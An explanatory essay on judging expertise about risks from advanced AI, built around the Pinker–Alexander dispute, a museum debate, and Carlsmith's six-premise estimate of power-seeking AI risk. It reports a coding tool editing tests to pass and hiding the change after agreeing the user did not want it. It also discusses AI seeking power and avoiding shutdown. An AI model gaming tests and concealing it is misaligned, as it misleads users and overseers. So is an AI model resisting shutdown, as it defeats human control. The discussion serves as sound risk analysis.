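# Who counts as an expert on risks from technologies that do not exist yet

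## What makes someone an expert, and why future technologies make it hard to tell

An expert is someone who knows and reasons about a subject well enough for other people to rely on their answers. Philosophers and sociologists have long studied what expertise consists of and how groups grant it, mostly in established fields such as medicine and physics. The idea is harder to apply to a technology that nobody has built yet, because no one can point to years of work with it. Governments, companies and voters still have to judge its dangers in advance. One example is advanced AI, meaning systems more capable than those in use now, up to systems that exceed humans at most intellectual work. Many of the people who argue about it in public trained in some other field.

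Steven Pinker holds a chair in psychology at Harvard and belongs to the US National Academy of Sciences (Shermer, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, 2026). In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (September 2026), he called most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous". He accepts that AI has real dangers but rejects the story in which it wipes people out. One of his arguments comes from his own field. In 2015 he wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted in Shermer, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, 2017). The reasoning, given in a passage quoted at the head of Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, is that despots and killers owe their urges to natural selection, which shaped certain hormone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate, and that an intelligent system need not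 have those circuits.

Pinker was answering Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker's later essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Neither man's profession is computing. Pinker's chair at Harvard shows that he is an expert in something, but a reader who knows little psychology and less computer science still has to decide what his argument is worth.

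### Evidence and skill

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), offers a definition that helps here. A set of questions makes up a field, and the set can be far narrower than a university discipline. A person counts as an expert in that field, at a given time, only if they have two things at that time: enough of the relevant evidence to answer the field's questions "reliably or responsibly", and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Someone who has read every drug trial but cannot follow the statistics falls short, and so does a brilliant statistician who has not read the trials. Pinker may easily meet both conditions for questions about human motives and fail one of them for questions about how software acquires its goals. (Ballantyne's name for passing judgement in a field where one lacks the evidence or the skills, while being competent in another,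 is epistemic trespassing.)

Expertise in this sense differs from social standing. Ballantyne observes that people who call someone an expert on a whole discipline are usually describing a position that comes with credentials and permission to speak with authority. Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik hold that nobody has expert authority on matters of public interest unless the public regards them as an expert. Watson (2025) disputes this in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, asking how many people would have to regard someone as an expert, and whether a public that trusted creationists and Darwinists equally would make both authoritative. Watson gives the example of the prophet Cassandra, who was correct even though nobody believed her.

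Watson's view is more convincing, partly because the rival view implies that a distrustful public cannot be mistaken about who is an expert. But Giubilini and colleagues are right that the usual substitute, relying on the majority of credentialled people, can go wrong when money or reputation biases the majority. A credential is evidence that someone has the knowledge and skill, and its strength depends on how well the awarding body can test for them.

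Experts can be wrong and still be experts. Ballantyne's example is Isaac Newton, who held many mistaken views but was an expert in the physics of his day because he had enough of the evidence then available and interpreted it well. In Ballantyne's view, an outsider who happens to hit on the truth is just lucky. If advanced AI turns out to be harmless, that alone will not show that Pinker was in a position to know.

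### Arguments and testimony

Often a reader can get some way without deciding who the experts are. Pinker's argument has four steps:

- The human drive to dominate comes from natural selection.
- Developers do not produce AI systems by that process.
- So intelligence alone gives no reason to expect the drive in a machine.
- So stories of an AI takeover have no basis.

Anyone can examine the move from the third step to the fourth, and it has a gap because it works only if a takeover requires a drive to dominate. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a different route at the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026) on 17 March 2026. He co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence, AI better than the best humans at every mental task, would kill everyone. In the transcript, published among the museum's *Isaac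 Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), he attributes the danger to "indifference," meaning that a very capable system pursues some goal its makers never intended, and people die as a side effect.

A person doesn't need a degree to see the gap in Pinker's argument. Ballantyne makes the same observation about Socrates, who could catch an Athenian politician in a contradiction without knowing anything about politics. The gap also doesn't depend on who presents the argument. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by other writers, makes a very similar argument, that intelligence no more creates a drive for domination than horns do. Soares's reply applies to both versions in the same way.

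Testimony is different, because accepting it means believing something because a particular person vouches for it, so it matters a great deal who that person is. Most real arguments rely partly on testimony. A lay reader will probably take the first step of Pinker's argument on trust, and his career in psychology is a good reason to do so. The second step also sounds safe, but a reader who wants to know what developers' methods produce instead of a drive to dominate has to ask someone who has studied the systems. A reader assessing Soares's argument has to do the same, because nobody can work out by reasoning alone whether training gives AI systems goals that no one intended, or whether such goals would survive as the systems improved.

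An argument can look complete to a reader who does not know what it leaves out. In the discussion around *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a commenter who admires Pinker's books complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing familiarity with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different final goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A reader who didn't know that idea might have checked all four of Pinker's steps and found nothing wrong. So even when an argument is set out in full, readers have to place a little trust in its author to know the main objections.

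Sometimes a speaker makes a prediction without showing any of the reasoning behind it. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, gives two examples. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the world economy, citing a proprietary database and more than 100 unnamed experts. The AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of catastrophe soon after human-level AI at "50/50", without explaining the number in that remark. Boyd worries that laypeople recognize experts partly by how they explain themselves and answer critics, so without an explanation they have little to distinguish an expert's guess from that of a non-expert, such as a film director.

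The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who hosted the museum debate, shows how easily a reader can misplace this kind of trust. He closed the evening by calling the branch of AI that leads to superintelligence "lethal" and urging a treaty under which no one would build it. He argued from the Cold War, when both sides came to the table once they understood that a nuclear exchange would kill everybody. That precedent is a reason to hope for a treaty, but it is not evidence that superintelligence is lethal. On that point Tyson had just said that he agreed with Soares, and he did not draw on astrophysics. A reader who counts him as a second, independent scientific voice is therefore in effect counting Soares twice.

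Judging an argument by who makes it is the *ad hominem* fallacy, but facts about the speaker matter when judging testimony. "Pinker is not a computer scientist" does not answer his reasoning about evolution. Jurors should likewise ignore a lawyer's character when they follow the lawyer's reasoning, but they should consider whether an eyewitness was wearing glasses. When a premise rests on someone's word, facts about that person help readers decide whether to believe it. Doubts about that premise can wrongly affect how readers judge the rest of the argument, so it helps to name the premise before asking about the person.

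### What is missing when the technology does not exist

Once readers know which premises about an ordinary technology they must take on trust, they can look for people with the right evidence and skill. Most of the usual ways to find such people are unavailable when nobody has built the technology.

First, a future technology provides no cases to study. Aviation engineers can study crashes, but nobody can study superintelligence because, as Soares said at the debate, it "doesn't exist yet". Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, criticized the story of doom on these grounds, saying it "presumes some discoveries that have not occurred yet". The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to Schmidt's own assurance, later in the same exchange, that a superintelligence could be contained.

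Feedback is scarce as well. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and over the years they can correct their habits. Nobody can check Alexander's estimate of the odds of human extinction against a run of similar cases, and if extinction happened, no one would be left to learn from it. Shorter-term predictions about what the next AI model will be able to do can be checked, and they test a related skill. Alexander (2026) presses Pinker hard on these predictions in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

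Watson lists the ways fields certify their own members: education, dissertation defences, certification, licensure and peer review. All of these require people who already know the answers, or at least know how to check them, and no one could write the answer key for an exam on controlling a superintelligence. Job titles are not much help either. Kate Crawford, another of the museum's panellists, is a distinguished professor of AI. For her book *Atlas of AI*, she visited lithium mines and data centres and talked to the workers who label training data. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor of computer and information science, told the same audience that he had worked with language models for nearly two decades before ChatGPT's success. Both know a great deal about AI, but a reader cannot tell from their titles whether either can predict how a superintelligence would behave.

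People do not agree on which fields are relevant. At the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018), which was about AI, Tyson introduced a computer scientist who approached the subject through economics, an astrophysicist who had turned to AI research, and three people from Google, IBM and the robot maker iRobot. The 2026 debate, also on AI, had six panellists instead of the usual five, "given the breadth of the topic". They included a statistician and a professor of technology and government, and none of the six had been on the 2018 panel.

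People also disagree about whether building the systems makes someone a more reliable judge of their risks. Soares told the audience that everyone close to the technology was warning about superintelligence, and he treated their closeness as a reason to listen. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Both claims can be true under Ballantyne's definition. Insiders may well have more of the evidence but interpret it worse because their careers depend on the technology.

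Ballantyne's view of expertise suggests that there can be a modest kind of expert on technologies that do not exist yet, someone whose account of the evidence deserves more trust than their verdict. If his definition required experts to give reliable answers, there might be no experts on the largest questions. But he wrote "reliably or responsibly", and he allows that a person can be an expert where the evidence is incomplete or misleading. He also thinks experts are well placed to see which of their field's questions remain open.

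### What has changed for AI

There is more evidence on AI than there used to be, because some of the systems that earlier writers could only imagine now exist. Soares told the museum audience that he used to have theoretical arguments and that "now we're seeing the data". (The transcript prints the passage under Schmidt's name, but the speaker is evidently Soares.) His example was Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. When a user asks it for a program that passes certain tests, it sometimes edits the tests to make them easier. When confronted, it agrees that the user didn't want this. When asked to try again, it may edit the tests again and hide the change better.

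Schmidt answered that the system will carry out all the steps if a user tells it to. Soares replied that it does so only "sometimes." Anyone with access to the tool can find out who is right by giving the instruction a few thousand times and counting how often it carries out every step. People who run such tests and know how they can go wrong are experts in Ballantyne's full sense, because they have evidence, skill and quick feedback.

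Part of the dispute between Pinker and Alexander has moved in the same direction. Pinker argues that pessimists treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that across generations of OpenAI's models, from GPT-2 to GPT-6, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each. Researchers can measure whether abilities rise together. Psychologists have spent a century measuring this in people, so Pinker's field has relevant skills for this question, which is separate from the one about alpha males.

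No present experiment includes a superintelligence, however. When Soares moves from a tool that cheats on tests to a system whose goals kill everyone, he goes beyond the data, and so does Schmidt when he says that such a system can be contained. Someone may be an expert on the measurements and have no comparable authority over the extrapolation. A reader who meets an argument of this kind can take it in the following order:

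1. Split it into questions that separate fields can answer.
2. Check, for each question, whether the speaker has left their own field and whether that matters.
3. Find out what kind of expertise the speaker has.
4. Test any intuition that the argument borrows from another field, such as evolution.
5. See whether a field of experts has formed around the question, and who decides on membership.
6. Ask whether the speaker has had any chance to learn good judgement, and read the track records.
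7. Combine the results into a weight for the argument.

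## Splitting an argument about AI into questions that separate fields can answer

No single profession studies whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The answer depends partly on how software acquires goals, partly on how governments react to accidents, and partly on what people would regard as a catastrophe. Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when a good answer needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. This can happen in three ways:

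- The evidence comes from more than one field.
- Interpreting the evidence takes skills from more than one field.
- Both the evidence and the skills come from more than one field.

One of his examples is the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study its cause, and a palaeontologist who knows every relevant fossil still has only part of the evidence. Another is free will, where the evidence has become much more varied. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers tested principles about freedom against thought experiments and treated the subject as one for philosophy alone. Then neuroscientists and psychologists claimed to have found unconscious precursors of apparently free choices, and experimental philosophers began to study what influences people's judgements about the thought experiments.

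Ballantyne adds that a question can be hybridized even while only one field is working on it. So even if computer scientists do most of the work on a question about AI, computer science may not be able to answer it alone.

### Narrower questions and conditional answers

An expert who notices the problem can switch to a narrower question. A metaphysician might stop saying whether people are free and say only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. This helps only if the narrower question belongs to one field. Ballantyne doubts that the question about compatibility does, because experiments on people's intuitions bear on it, and so does the philosophy of science, which studies what a law of nature is.

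The expert can also say what would follow if another field showed that something was true. Ballantyne counts such a conditional statement as part of the expert's own field, since the expert vouches only for the link. Pinker could say that if the methods that produce AI systems differ from natural selection in the right respects, those systems will not acquire a drive to dominate in the way that humans did. His training covers that link, but whether the methods do differ in those respects is a question for machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from data, on which present AI is based.

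Conditional answers go wrong when the audience hears them without the "if", or when the conclusion goes beyond what the expert's field can support, as the last step of Pinker's argument does.

### Which fields to ask, and which question

Most public decisions about technology involve disputes about both facts and priorities. In *Expertise revisited II* (2016), the sociologists Collins, Evans and Weinel separate a technical phase, in which people try to find out how the world is, from a political phase, in which they decide what they want. The phases are aspects of one decision and need not come in order. People need relevant expertise or experience to have a say in the technical phase, but a stake in the outcome is enough in the political phase. Politicians may overrule expert advice, but they must describe it accurately.

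Political framing is the choice of which question to ask, such as whether to treat an issue as a public health problem or an economic one. Technical formulation is the choice of which fields are needed to answer that question. Collins and colleagues call these fields the target expertise. People easily confuse the two choices, both of which come before any answer. Collins and colleagues think citizens should have a say in the framing, and that people with technical knowledge should then choose the fields.

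Technical people can formulate a question wrongly. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, fallout contaminated sheep pastures in Cumbria, in north-west England. According to Collins and colleagues, government scientists treated the problem as one of "the half-lives of radioactive isotopes and their interactions with soils and vegetation". Described that way, the problem called for physics, chemistry and soil science, and the farmers had nothing to add. But officials needed to know how to manage sheep on those hills, and the farmers knew a great deal about that. A better description would have been "the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pastures". Collins and colleagues class this as a technical mistake because they assume nobody had political reasons for wanting the sheep to stay radioactive.

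Disputes about AI involve the same two choices. When Ball complains that apocalyptic fantasies distract from AI's real problems, he is partly objecting to the framing, and no estimate of the odds of extinction would answer that objection. The claim that only machine learning researchers can judge those odds is about technical formulation, and it could be wrong in the way the scientists in Cumbria were wrong.

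### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Some authors do much of the splitting themselves. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith set out the case for worry as six premises and gave each a probability. He had studied philosophy and was working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His argument is about what he calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

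The table shortens his wording. A field appears in the table if its evidence or skills could change the answer. AI safety is the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it.

| Premise (by 2070) | Kind of question | Fields that bear on it | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | Empirical | Machine learning, computer hardware, economics | 65% |
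| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | Mainly empirical | Economics, business, machine learning | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | Empirical and conceptual | Machine learning, AI safety, philosophy, mathematics | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | Empirical | AI safety, computer security, law, study of accidents | 65% |
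| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Empirical and conceptual | Political science, military strategy, computer security, history | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | Mainly values | Ethics, philosophy of mind | 95% |

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true. Multiplying the six gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, and in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at "double-digit", this time without the 2070 deadline. He gave no new numbers for the premises with either revision, so readers cannot tell whether he became more worried because of machine learning, politics or something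 else.

Even a single premise can need splitting again. Premises 3 and 4 both lean on the thesis of instrumental convergence. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments for it tend to run together:

- Power would help an agent to reach many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
- Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

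Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Separating the claim that money would be useful to him from the claim that he would do anything to get it is a philosopher's skill, so readers can give the distinction a good deal of weight.

Thorstad also makes an empirical argument, for which his training is less useful. He argues that capable systems will understand morality too well to pursue a badly specified goal at any cost. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster. The model refused and gave moral reasons. People who test these systems should judge how well such an answer predicts what a system does. One refusal in a chat is weak evidence next to Soares's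 example of Claude Code, which sometimes kept editing tests after agreeing that the user didn't want it to.

Premise 3 also involves mathematics. Thorstad discusses a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their simplified model, an agent that is switched off stays off for ever, while other actions keep further options open. They showed that most ways of assigning values to the possible outcomes favour staying switched on. A mathematician can check the proof without knowing anything about AI. Thorstad objects that we can learn little from counting possible values about which ones a training process is likely to produce. If someone shuffled Thorstad's own values, he might prefer robbing an old lady to helping her across the street, but he could not easily have turned out that way. The objection is sound, but it doesn't settle which values training does produce,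 which is a question for researchers in machine learning and AI safety.

Researchers can study parts of that question now. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces Carlsmith's premises with closely related claims, some much narrower. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Another is that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals. Experimenters can look for such knowledge and such goals in existing models, but they can hardly test premise 3 that way as Carlsmith worded it.

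Premises 4 and 5 depend partly on the history of technology and the study of regulation, fields that a reader could easily leave out. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and to prompt product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. He notes that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that societies have refrained from cloning humans. He calls this history his "current impression". Historians of technology and scholars of regulation could tell him whether it is accurate, and their answer might change both premises. Consulting only machine learning researchers about these premises would repeat the mistake made in Cumbria.

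### How one premise moves the total

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about the same six premises. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions, and most are outsiders to most of the fields involved. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports the group's median answers from May 2023. The last column below shows how Carlsmith's original 5.1% changes when the superforecasters' number replaces his for one premise and his other five numbers stay the same.

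| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Total after changing only this premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 6. That is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

Because the total is a product, cutting any one number to an eighth cuts the total to an eighth, as happens with premise 5. A person who knows nothing about machine learning can therefore lower the estimated risk from 5% to well under 1% with a single judgement about politics and war. That may be reasonable, since premise 5 is largely about those subjects, but it means that the forecasters' knowledge of them matters much more here than their knowledge of computing.

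The split also shows where the two sides agree. Multiplying only the first four premises gives the chance that power-seeking AI does at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. That chance is 13.5% on Carlsmith's numbers and about 10% on the superforecasters', which is close for an event this large. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what would happen afterwards and how bad it would be, so a public debate about the abilities of the next model would miss most of it.

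People who give similar totals can still disagree about the premises. Open Philanthropy also asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the report. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, put the overall risk at 2%, as did an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team. Wallace gave premise 1 only 10% but thought trillion-dollar damage 95% likely if the earlier premises held, while the engineer put these at 90% and 10%. New evidence that APS systems were coming soon would have raised Wallace's total several times over but barely changed the engineer's.

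All of these estimates are old, and the technology they concern keeps changing. Carlsmith's forecast for premise 1 predates the current generation of AI agents, and he invited readers to replace his number with their own.

### Premises that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives the right total only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Suppose controlling the goals of AI systems is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, premises 3 and 4 each have a 90% chance of being true. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the chance that both are true is 41%, because they tend to be true together. The correct method is to multiply the 50% chance of premise 3 by the chance of premise 4 given that premise 3 is true, which is 82% in this example.

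Carlsmith words his premises conditionally for this reason. Thorstad drops the conditions when he restates them. That does no harm in an essay about concepts, but a reader who assigned probabilities to his versions and multiplied them would make this error. Keeping the conditions may not be enough. Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine fully what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the overall probability. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

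The superforecasters' answers may include an example of this. Multiplying their median estimates for the six premises gives about 0.2%, but when they directly estimated the chance that all six were true, their figure was 1%, five times higher. Part of the gap could be a statistical artifact, because a group's medians for each premise need not multiply to its median for all of them together.

Soares thinks the long chain of premises makes the risk look much smaller than it is. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he replaced the six premises with three and got about 77%, which he suspected was still too low because he had not fully allowed for the fallacy himself. He wrote that the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% was stark enough to imply that they disagreed about the substance as well as the method.

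Using fewer premises is also risky, since a short argument can hide steps that all have to be true. Carlsmith tried a three-premise version too and again got about 5%, but he admits he was used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent, so the match proves little. When he entered low and high guesses for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Splitting an argument is very useful for finding where people disagree and which experts to consult, but the final number deserves much less trust.

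### Value judgements that look technical

Premise 6 is one of the factors multiplied together, but no experiment could settle it. Thorstad lists several philosophical grounds for rejecting it. Some philosophers hold that the world is no better for containing happy people who would otherwise never have existed. Others fear that our descendants would suffer, or think that whatever replaced us might be wiser than we are. Facts could also bear on the premise, such as whether the AI systems would be conscious and what they would do with the future. But people who agreed on those facts could still disagree about whether something terrible had happened.

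One reason Carlsmith gives for not deferring to the superforecasters' 40% on premise 6 is that the premise is largely a matter of ethics, while their records are in forecasting. He is right, but his own 95% is not a measurement either, and in 2021 he wrote that he had not thought about the premise very much. The cleanest solution is to stop the multiplication at premise 5 and report the chance that humanity permanently loses power, which is 5.4% on Carlsmith's numbers and about 0.5% on the superforecasters'. Readers can then apply their own values. Leaving out premise 6 changes Carlsmith's estimate little but more than doubles the superforecasters'.

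Collins and colleagues use the dispute over the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea, to show what happens when people do not separate technical questions from political ones. Campaigners prevented it from being sunk at sea, but all parties to the technical debate eventually agreed that sinking it would have been better for the environment than dismantling it on land. They suggest that part of the opposition came from a belief in the purity of the sea, which no study of fish populations could have confirmed or refuted. They regard keeping the sea pure as a legitimate political aim so long as nobody presents it as a finding about pollution.

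Politicians can use the same confusion to avoid responsibility. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, declined to distribute antiretroviral drugs against HIV, citing disputes he had found on the internet as proof that scientists disagreed about them, though scientists largely agreed that the drugs worked. Collins and colleagues accuse Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan of claiming that economists agreed on their policies when they did not. In the case of AI, a government might say that "the experts put the risk at 1%" without mentioning that someone had to decide what counted as a catastrophe and someone else had to decide whether 1% was acceptable.

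### Who chooses the fields

If a wrong list of fields can spoil an answer, someone has to check the list. Collins and colleagues do not think politicians or the public can do this unaided. They cite AD-X2, a battery additive, Laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy, and the scare over the MMR vaccine, where lay people or politicians backed claims that specialists had good grounds to reject. The Cumbrian case shows that specialists may do no better, because they tend to see the parts of a problem that their own methods can handle.

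They propose a mixed panel, which they call The Owls because owls can turn their heads to look in opposite directions. Some members would be working experts in the technical fields, and others would be social scientists who study how science operates. The panel would choose the relevant expertise and report how strongly the experts agreed, so that politicians could not exaggerate or deny a consensus.

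This is better than leaving the choice to either group, but someone must still appoint the working experts before the panel has decided which fields count, and that is one of the main disputes about advanced AI. A panel of machine learning researchers and sociologists might overlook military historians. Ballantyne faces a similar problem when he advises experts to test their answers on a colleague from the other field. He concedes that an outsider may not be able to tell whether the colleague represents that field fairly.

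Readers can ask why each field on a list of relevant expertise belongs there. A person who wants to add a field should be able to name some evidence or skill from it that could change our assessment of a particular premise. The Cumbrian farmers could easily have passed this test because they knew how their sheep grazed. Many well-known commentators on AI could pass it for only one or two of Carlsmith's premises.

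## Checking whether the speaker has left their field, and whether that matters

Once readers know which fields a premise needs, they can compare them with the speaker's own, and often the two don't match. Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against nuclear weapons, and then told the public that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers ran studies, concluded that the vitamin did neither, and dismissed him as a crank, while Pauling accused them of fraud.

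Ballantyne's paper on epistemic trespassing opens with Pauling and also mentions Tyson, the host of the museum debate, for calling philosophy "useless". But outsiders are sometimes right, so a reader who finds that a speaker has left their field still has to work out whether it matters. The physicist Luis Alvarez, for example, had no training in fossils when he helped discover what killed the dinosaurs.

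### Why leaving one's field weakens a judgement

An expert who answers a question that also belongs to another field may lack that field's evidence, its skills, or both. The evidence is usually easier to learn than the skills. A statistician who has never looked at test results for AI systems could catch up with a few months of reading, while a philosopher who cannot tell a sound experiment from a flawed one might need years of practice.

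When experts notice that they are in one of these positions, they gain what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how someone formed a belief rather than directly about whether it is true. If you learn that a thermometer is unreliable, you have reason to trust its reading less, even though you have learned nothing about whether the room is warm. Ballantyne's principle is that experts who realize they lack another field's evidence about a claim, or the skills to interpret it, have reason to lower their confidence in the claim unless they have a good defence. He leaves open how far they should lower it.

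The principle restricts only confident opinions, so people remain free to investigate. It also doesn't require anyone to consult every relevant field. Ballantyne gives the example of a mechanic who knows two reliable tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. If the quick test finds no fault, the mechanic can reasonably skip the long one. Trespassers are in a worse position because they know, or ought to know, that their own field is not enough to answer the question.

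### Three defences

A speaker might reply that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. That is a good reason to ignore astrologers, who have techniques the rest of us lack but no reliable way of establishing their claims. Both sides use this defence in debates about AI. Some critics dismiss everything written about AI takeover as science fiction, and some pessimists dismiss history and economics because superintelligence would have no precedent. Ballantyne points out that it takes a lot of knowledge to see that a field is empty. Many philosophers have told him that a famous problem in his own specialty was a waste of time.

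The speaker might also say that evidence from their own field settles the matter. A physicist, for example, can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without studying its gears. Few arguments about advanced AI are that conclusive. Ballantyne asks why informed people would still be debating a question if someone already had conclusive evidence, and a speaker who relies on this defence needs an answer.

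Ballantyne expects that speakers who have left their field will most often defend themselves by saying that their skills carry over. The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that philosophers of religion have no expertise that a scientist would lack. Many people who comment on AI seem to assume that their own training in clear thinking carries over in a similar way. Even if it does, they may still lack the relevant evidence.

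### Whether skills carry over

Psychologists have studied this question for more than a century under the name of transfer, which means using something learned in one setting in a new one. In 1908 Charles Judd had schoolboys throw darts at a target under water, and in 1941 Hendrickson and Schroeder repeated the experiment with air guns. Light bends at the surface of water, so a boy who aimed where the target appeared to be would almost certainly miss. The experimenters explained refraction to some of the boys and told the others only to try to hit the target. When they then changed the target's depth, the boys who knew the principle needed fewer shots to adjust.

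This is encouraging, but the boys were using the same gun in the same place for the same purpose, soon after the lesson. In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed a way to describe how far learning transfers. They separated what a person transfers, such as a principle or a rule of thumb, from the context, which includes the subject matter, the physical setting, the time elapsed and the purpose. Transfer is near when the old and new contexts are similar and far when they are not, and researchers are often pessimistic about the evidence for far transfer. An astrophysicist who starts answering questions about the mind has moved much further from the original context than the boys in Cincinnati did. Ballantyne and Dunning write in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that skills become less likely to transfer "the further trespassers stray from 'home'".

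Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed in 1980 how easily people miss a useful parallel. They asked participants how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. Most of them could solve the tumour problem when told to use the story, but without that hint most didn't see that the story was relevant and failed to solve it.

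Samuel Wineburg tested people more like the experts in public debates. In a study published in 1991, he gave professional historians and high school seniors fragmentary, conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fight of the American Revolution. The historians asked who had written each document and why, while the students judged the documents by their own experience. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods still outperformed the students. Their reading habits carried over to an unfamiliar period, but did not fully make up for not knowing it.

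The students had also transferred something, but it was the wrong thing. Psychologists call this overzealous transfer. In another study, experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. One boy who answered 36 said this was the kind of thing you do in such problems.

Later research has mostly supported the pessimists about far transfer. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of training in chess, music and working memory. The benefits for other abilities were small, and close to zero in the better-designed experiments. But most of the people in these studies were children or ordinary adults, so the results are limited evidence about a professor with thirty years of practice.

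The few studies of advanced training are more mixed. James Voss and colleagues asked several groups in 1983 how to improve Soviet agriculture, and the chemists among them reasoned much more like undergraduates than like specialists on the Soviet Union. In 1988 Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found that two years of graduate school in psychology or medicine made students better at statistical reasoning about everyday problems, but two years in chemistry did not. Wineburg later watched two historians read documents about Abraham Lincoln, and the one who didn't know the period was confused at first but ended up close to the specialist's interpretation. That study had only two people, but its result fits the others. Methods for handling messy evidence seem to transfer fairly well between subjects with similar kinds of evidence, but knowledge of what matters in a subject has to come from that subject.

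Ballantyne concludes that trespassers can rarely be confident that their skills have transferred. Advice such as "consider other explanations" helps only someone who knows enough to think of them. He says that if a classical pianist claims they can play bebop without having studied it, we should ask for a demonstration. A person who knows that two fields share the same underlying structure has a better case, but to have reason to believe this, they usually need to ask someone who knows the other field.

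Speakers who have left their field may be less likely than others to notice it. Ballantyne cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend to overrate their knowledge of it. Critics argue that part of the effect is a statistical artifact, so a speaker's confidence is not a reliable sign of ignorance, but it is not good evidence of competence either.

### Four replies to Ballantyne

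The principle applies to people who recognize that they have left their field, and Pauling apparently never recognized it. In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, DiPaolo (2021) wants an account that also covers people like him. DiPaolo argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority and neglects the vulnerability of novices, who cannot see where the expertise ends. Some of the 47 climate scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* had the same worry about colleagues who "fluidly move across boundaries" without telling the audience. They also found it hard to say where one area of expertise stopped and the next began.

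DiPaolo is probably right about what Pauling owed the public. But a reader deciding how far to rely on a claim still needs Ballantyne's account, because an honest warning doesn't make the claim more accurate.

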